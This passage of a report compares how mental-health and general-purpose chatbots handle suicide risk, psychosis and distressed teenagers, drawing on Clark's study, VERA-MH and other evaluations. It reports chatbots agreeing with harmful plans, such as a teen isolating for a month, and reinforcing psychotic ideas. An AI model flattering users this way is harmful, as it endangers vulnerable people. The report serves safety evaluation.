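The most useful independent comparison is a small study, *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025). Clark posed as three teenagers in conversations with ten chatbots: a depressed girl of 15 who had stopped going to school, a manic boy of 16 who had stopped taking his medication, and a boy of 14 in trouble with the law. Each asked the chatbot to support two bad ideas, such as dropping out of school, trying cocaine, or going on a date with a 24-year-old teacher. Clark pressed for a clear position and counted only explicit support.

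| Kind of chatbot | Products | Bad ideas endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose, told to act as a therapist | ChatGPT, Gemini | 2 of 12 (17%) |
| Purpose-built | Abby, Earkick Panda, Life Coach Robin, Talkie | 6 of 24 (25%) |
| Therapist characters on Character.AI | Shane, Psychologist | 4 of 12 (33%) |
| Companions | Nomi, Replika | 8 of 12 (67%) |

These totals come from Clark's counts for each chatbot, which add up to 20 endorsements, although the text gives 19.

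The purpose-built tools did no better than ChatGPT and Gemini. Three of the four endorsed one idea each, as the general assistants did, and Earkick Panda endorsed three. One of the four, Life Coach Robin, was a customised version of ChatGPT. With so few conversations, the difference between the general assistants' 17% and the purpose-built tools' 25% is not meaningful. The companions' much higher rate is harder to dismiss, and is a good reason not to count them as mental health tools.

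Nine of the ten chatbots supported the depressed girl's plan to stay in her bedroom for a month without talking to another human. Some called it mature or brave, and some offered to write to her parents defending it. Six chatbots endorsed only one idea, which was this plan for at least five of them. The girl had said that her urges to hurt herself eased when she was alone, so the plan sounded like self-care. A chatbot that tends to agree with users would be expected to make this mistake, and being sold as therapy did not prevent it.

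The chatbots responded firmly to open talk of suicide, and all of them opposed using cocaine. But when the girl hinted at suicide by speaking of joining her AI friends in another life, three chatbots supported the idea, including both companion chatbots. Clark doubts that these three understood what she meant.

One person played every teenager and scored every answer. During the conversations, that person praised the chatbots for being supportive, which may have made the chatbots more likely to agree. The companies have since had more than a year to update their products.

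Two larger studies fit these results. One sent suicidal messages to 24 mental health chatbots and five general-purpose ones, and its results suggest that the mental health products fall short, Scienceline reported. The other, by Ryan Brewster and colleagues, looked at 25 chatbots and teenage health crises. All the general assistants had a content policy on self-harm, compared with 46.7% of the companion chatbots, according to HealthDay's *Companion chatbots have fewer safeguards for teens than general assistant chatbots* (2025).

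### VERA-MH

VERA-MH is an open-source test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk. Spring Health, a mental health care company, led much of its development. A language model plays a user based on one of 100 profiles that clinicians helped design, ten of which involve no suicide risk. After a conversation of up to 30 turns, another model answers up to 35 short questions about whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it, guided the user to human help, was supportive, and was honest about the limits of AI.

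In *VERA-MH*, Belli, Bentley and colleagues (2026) applied the test to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4, but not to any purpose-built tool. They estimate that testing one company's chatbot costs about $220, which the makers of purpose-built tools could easily afford.

In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, which used an earlier version of the test, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) had six Spring Health clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with the general-purpose models GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. According to the AI judge, in half of the conversations the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was in danger. It left out a valid 24-hour crisis service in 12% of conversations and shared information about suicide methods in only 2%.

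The models' most common serious fault was therefore failing to ask questions. The therapists in Scholich's study, who asked for far more detail than the chatbots did, had pointed to the same weakness in everyday conversations. Slingshot's four test sets mostly measure whether a model gives out dangerous information, a much rarer failure here.

The clinicians agreed with each other fairly well, at 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The AI judge's agreement with their consensus was 0.81. But the judge missed 15% to 23% of the ratings of high potential harm that the clinicians had agreed on, depending on which model did the judging. The simulated users were also either more or less guarded than intended in most conversations, which matters because people who only hint at suicide are the hardest to help.

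VERA-MH scores only the chatbot's words. It doesn't count pop-up banners or staff who take over the conversation, so Ash's classifier wouldn't raise Ash's score. A tool that connects users to a clinician within a minute could score the same as one that only gives them a phone number.

Spring Health's chief product officer, Mathew, reports in *How We Measured the Safety of our Mental Health AI* that the company's AI scored 82 out of 100 on the test, up from 76 at the first attempt, and did better than general-purpose chatbots. This AI helps people prepare for a first session with a therapist and passes anyone at risk to a licensed clinician, so its job is narrower than ChatGPT's. Spring Health also helped to write the test, and it changed the product in response to the first result before taking the test again. The changes may well have made the product safer, since they gave users more support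 while they waited for a clinician. But Belli and colleagues themselves warn that, without independent checks, companies can tune a product to the fixed profiles or publish only their best results. The earlier *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) called it unwise to reduce safety to a single score.

### Simulated psychosis

Psychosis is a harder test of a chatbot trained to please, because an agreeable reply can support a delusion. In a study published in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026, Elaine Shen and colleagues sent messages with signs of psychosis to three versions of ChatGPT, according to Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users' Psychotic Ideations*. All three often gave inappropriate or only partly appropriate replies, JAMA Network reported. GPT-5 did better than the free product, which most people use. The researchers consider this difference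 important because people at risk of psychosis may be more likely to be poor.

The study became known for the number in the headline of Dolan (2026), *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The figure probably compares replies to psychotic messages with replies to ordinary ones. It can't compare the free version with a paid one, because all three versions failed often, and 26 times a failure rate of even 4% would be more than 100%.

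The study did not include any purpose-built tools. Slingshot's audit of Ash did not cover delusions or mania, and SonderMind excludes people with psychosis from its app. There is therefore no evidence on which kind of chatbot handles psychosis better.

### Large differences within each kind

Chatbots of the same kind differ so much that their kind is a poor guide to safety. In Slingshot's tests, GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies about self-harm more than three times as often as GPT-5. *Between Help and Harm*, a study of five general-purpose models, found that GPT-5-nano was significantly safer in simulated crises than GPT-4o-mini, an older small model from the same company. Among the purpose-built tools Clark tested, one endorsed three times as many bad ideas as each of the others.

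Newer versions of a model are not always safer. Rosebud's *Introducing CARE* tested models on five single-message crisis scenarios, with 50 replies from each model. Gemini 3 Pro Preview had no critical failures, but its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, failed critically 20% of the time. The rate was 4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18% for GPT-6 Astra. Rosebud makes a journaling app, so it may have an interest in the results, and five messages are too few to rank models reliably. Still, a hospital that approved a chatbot based on last year's results could now be recommending one that responds very differently in a crisis.

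For anyone choosing a chatbot for people at risk, its type is less informative than which version was tested, who tested it, and what happens after it detects danger. In the Therabot trial, staff stepped in. Ash displays a banner, and ChatGPT may alert a relative if the user has set that up. These responses matter as much as the model's training, and a company can add them to either kind of chatbot.

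Specialisation can still make safeguards easier to provide. Nearly every conversation with Ash concerns someone's mental health, so Slingshot can search for missed cases much more easily than a service with a billion users could. But a buyer has to check that the company does this. Torous expects general-purpose models to keep getting safer quickly, and thinks companies with specialised tools will have to justify them by testing them against those models.

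Tests of individual conversations can also miss harm that builds slowly. Morrin and co-authors argue that people can get worse over days or weeks, losing sleep, using the chatbot compulsively and withdrawing from other people, even if it never writes anything overtly unsafe. These tests might all miss a man who talks to a kind and sensible chatbot until four every morning. To notice him, a company would have to monitor when and how long he uses it as well as what it tells him.
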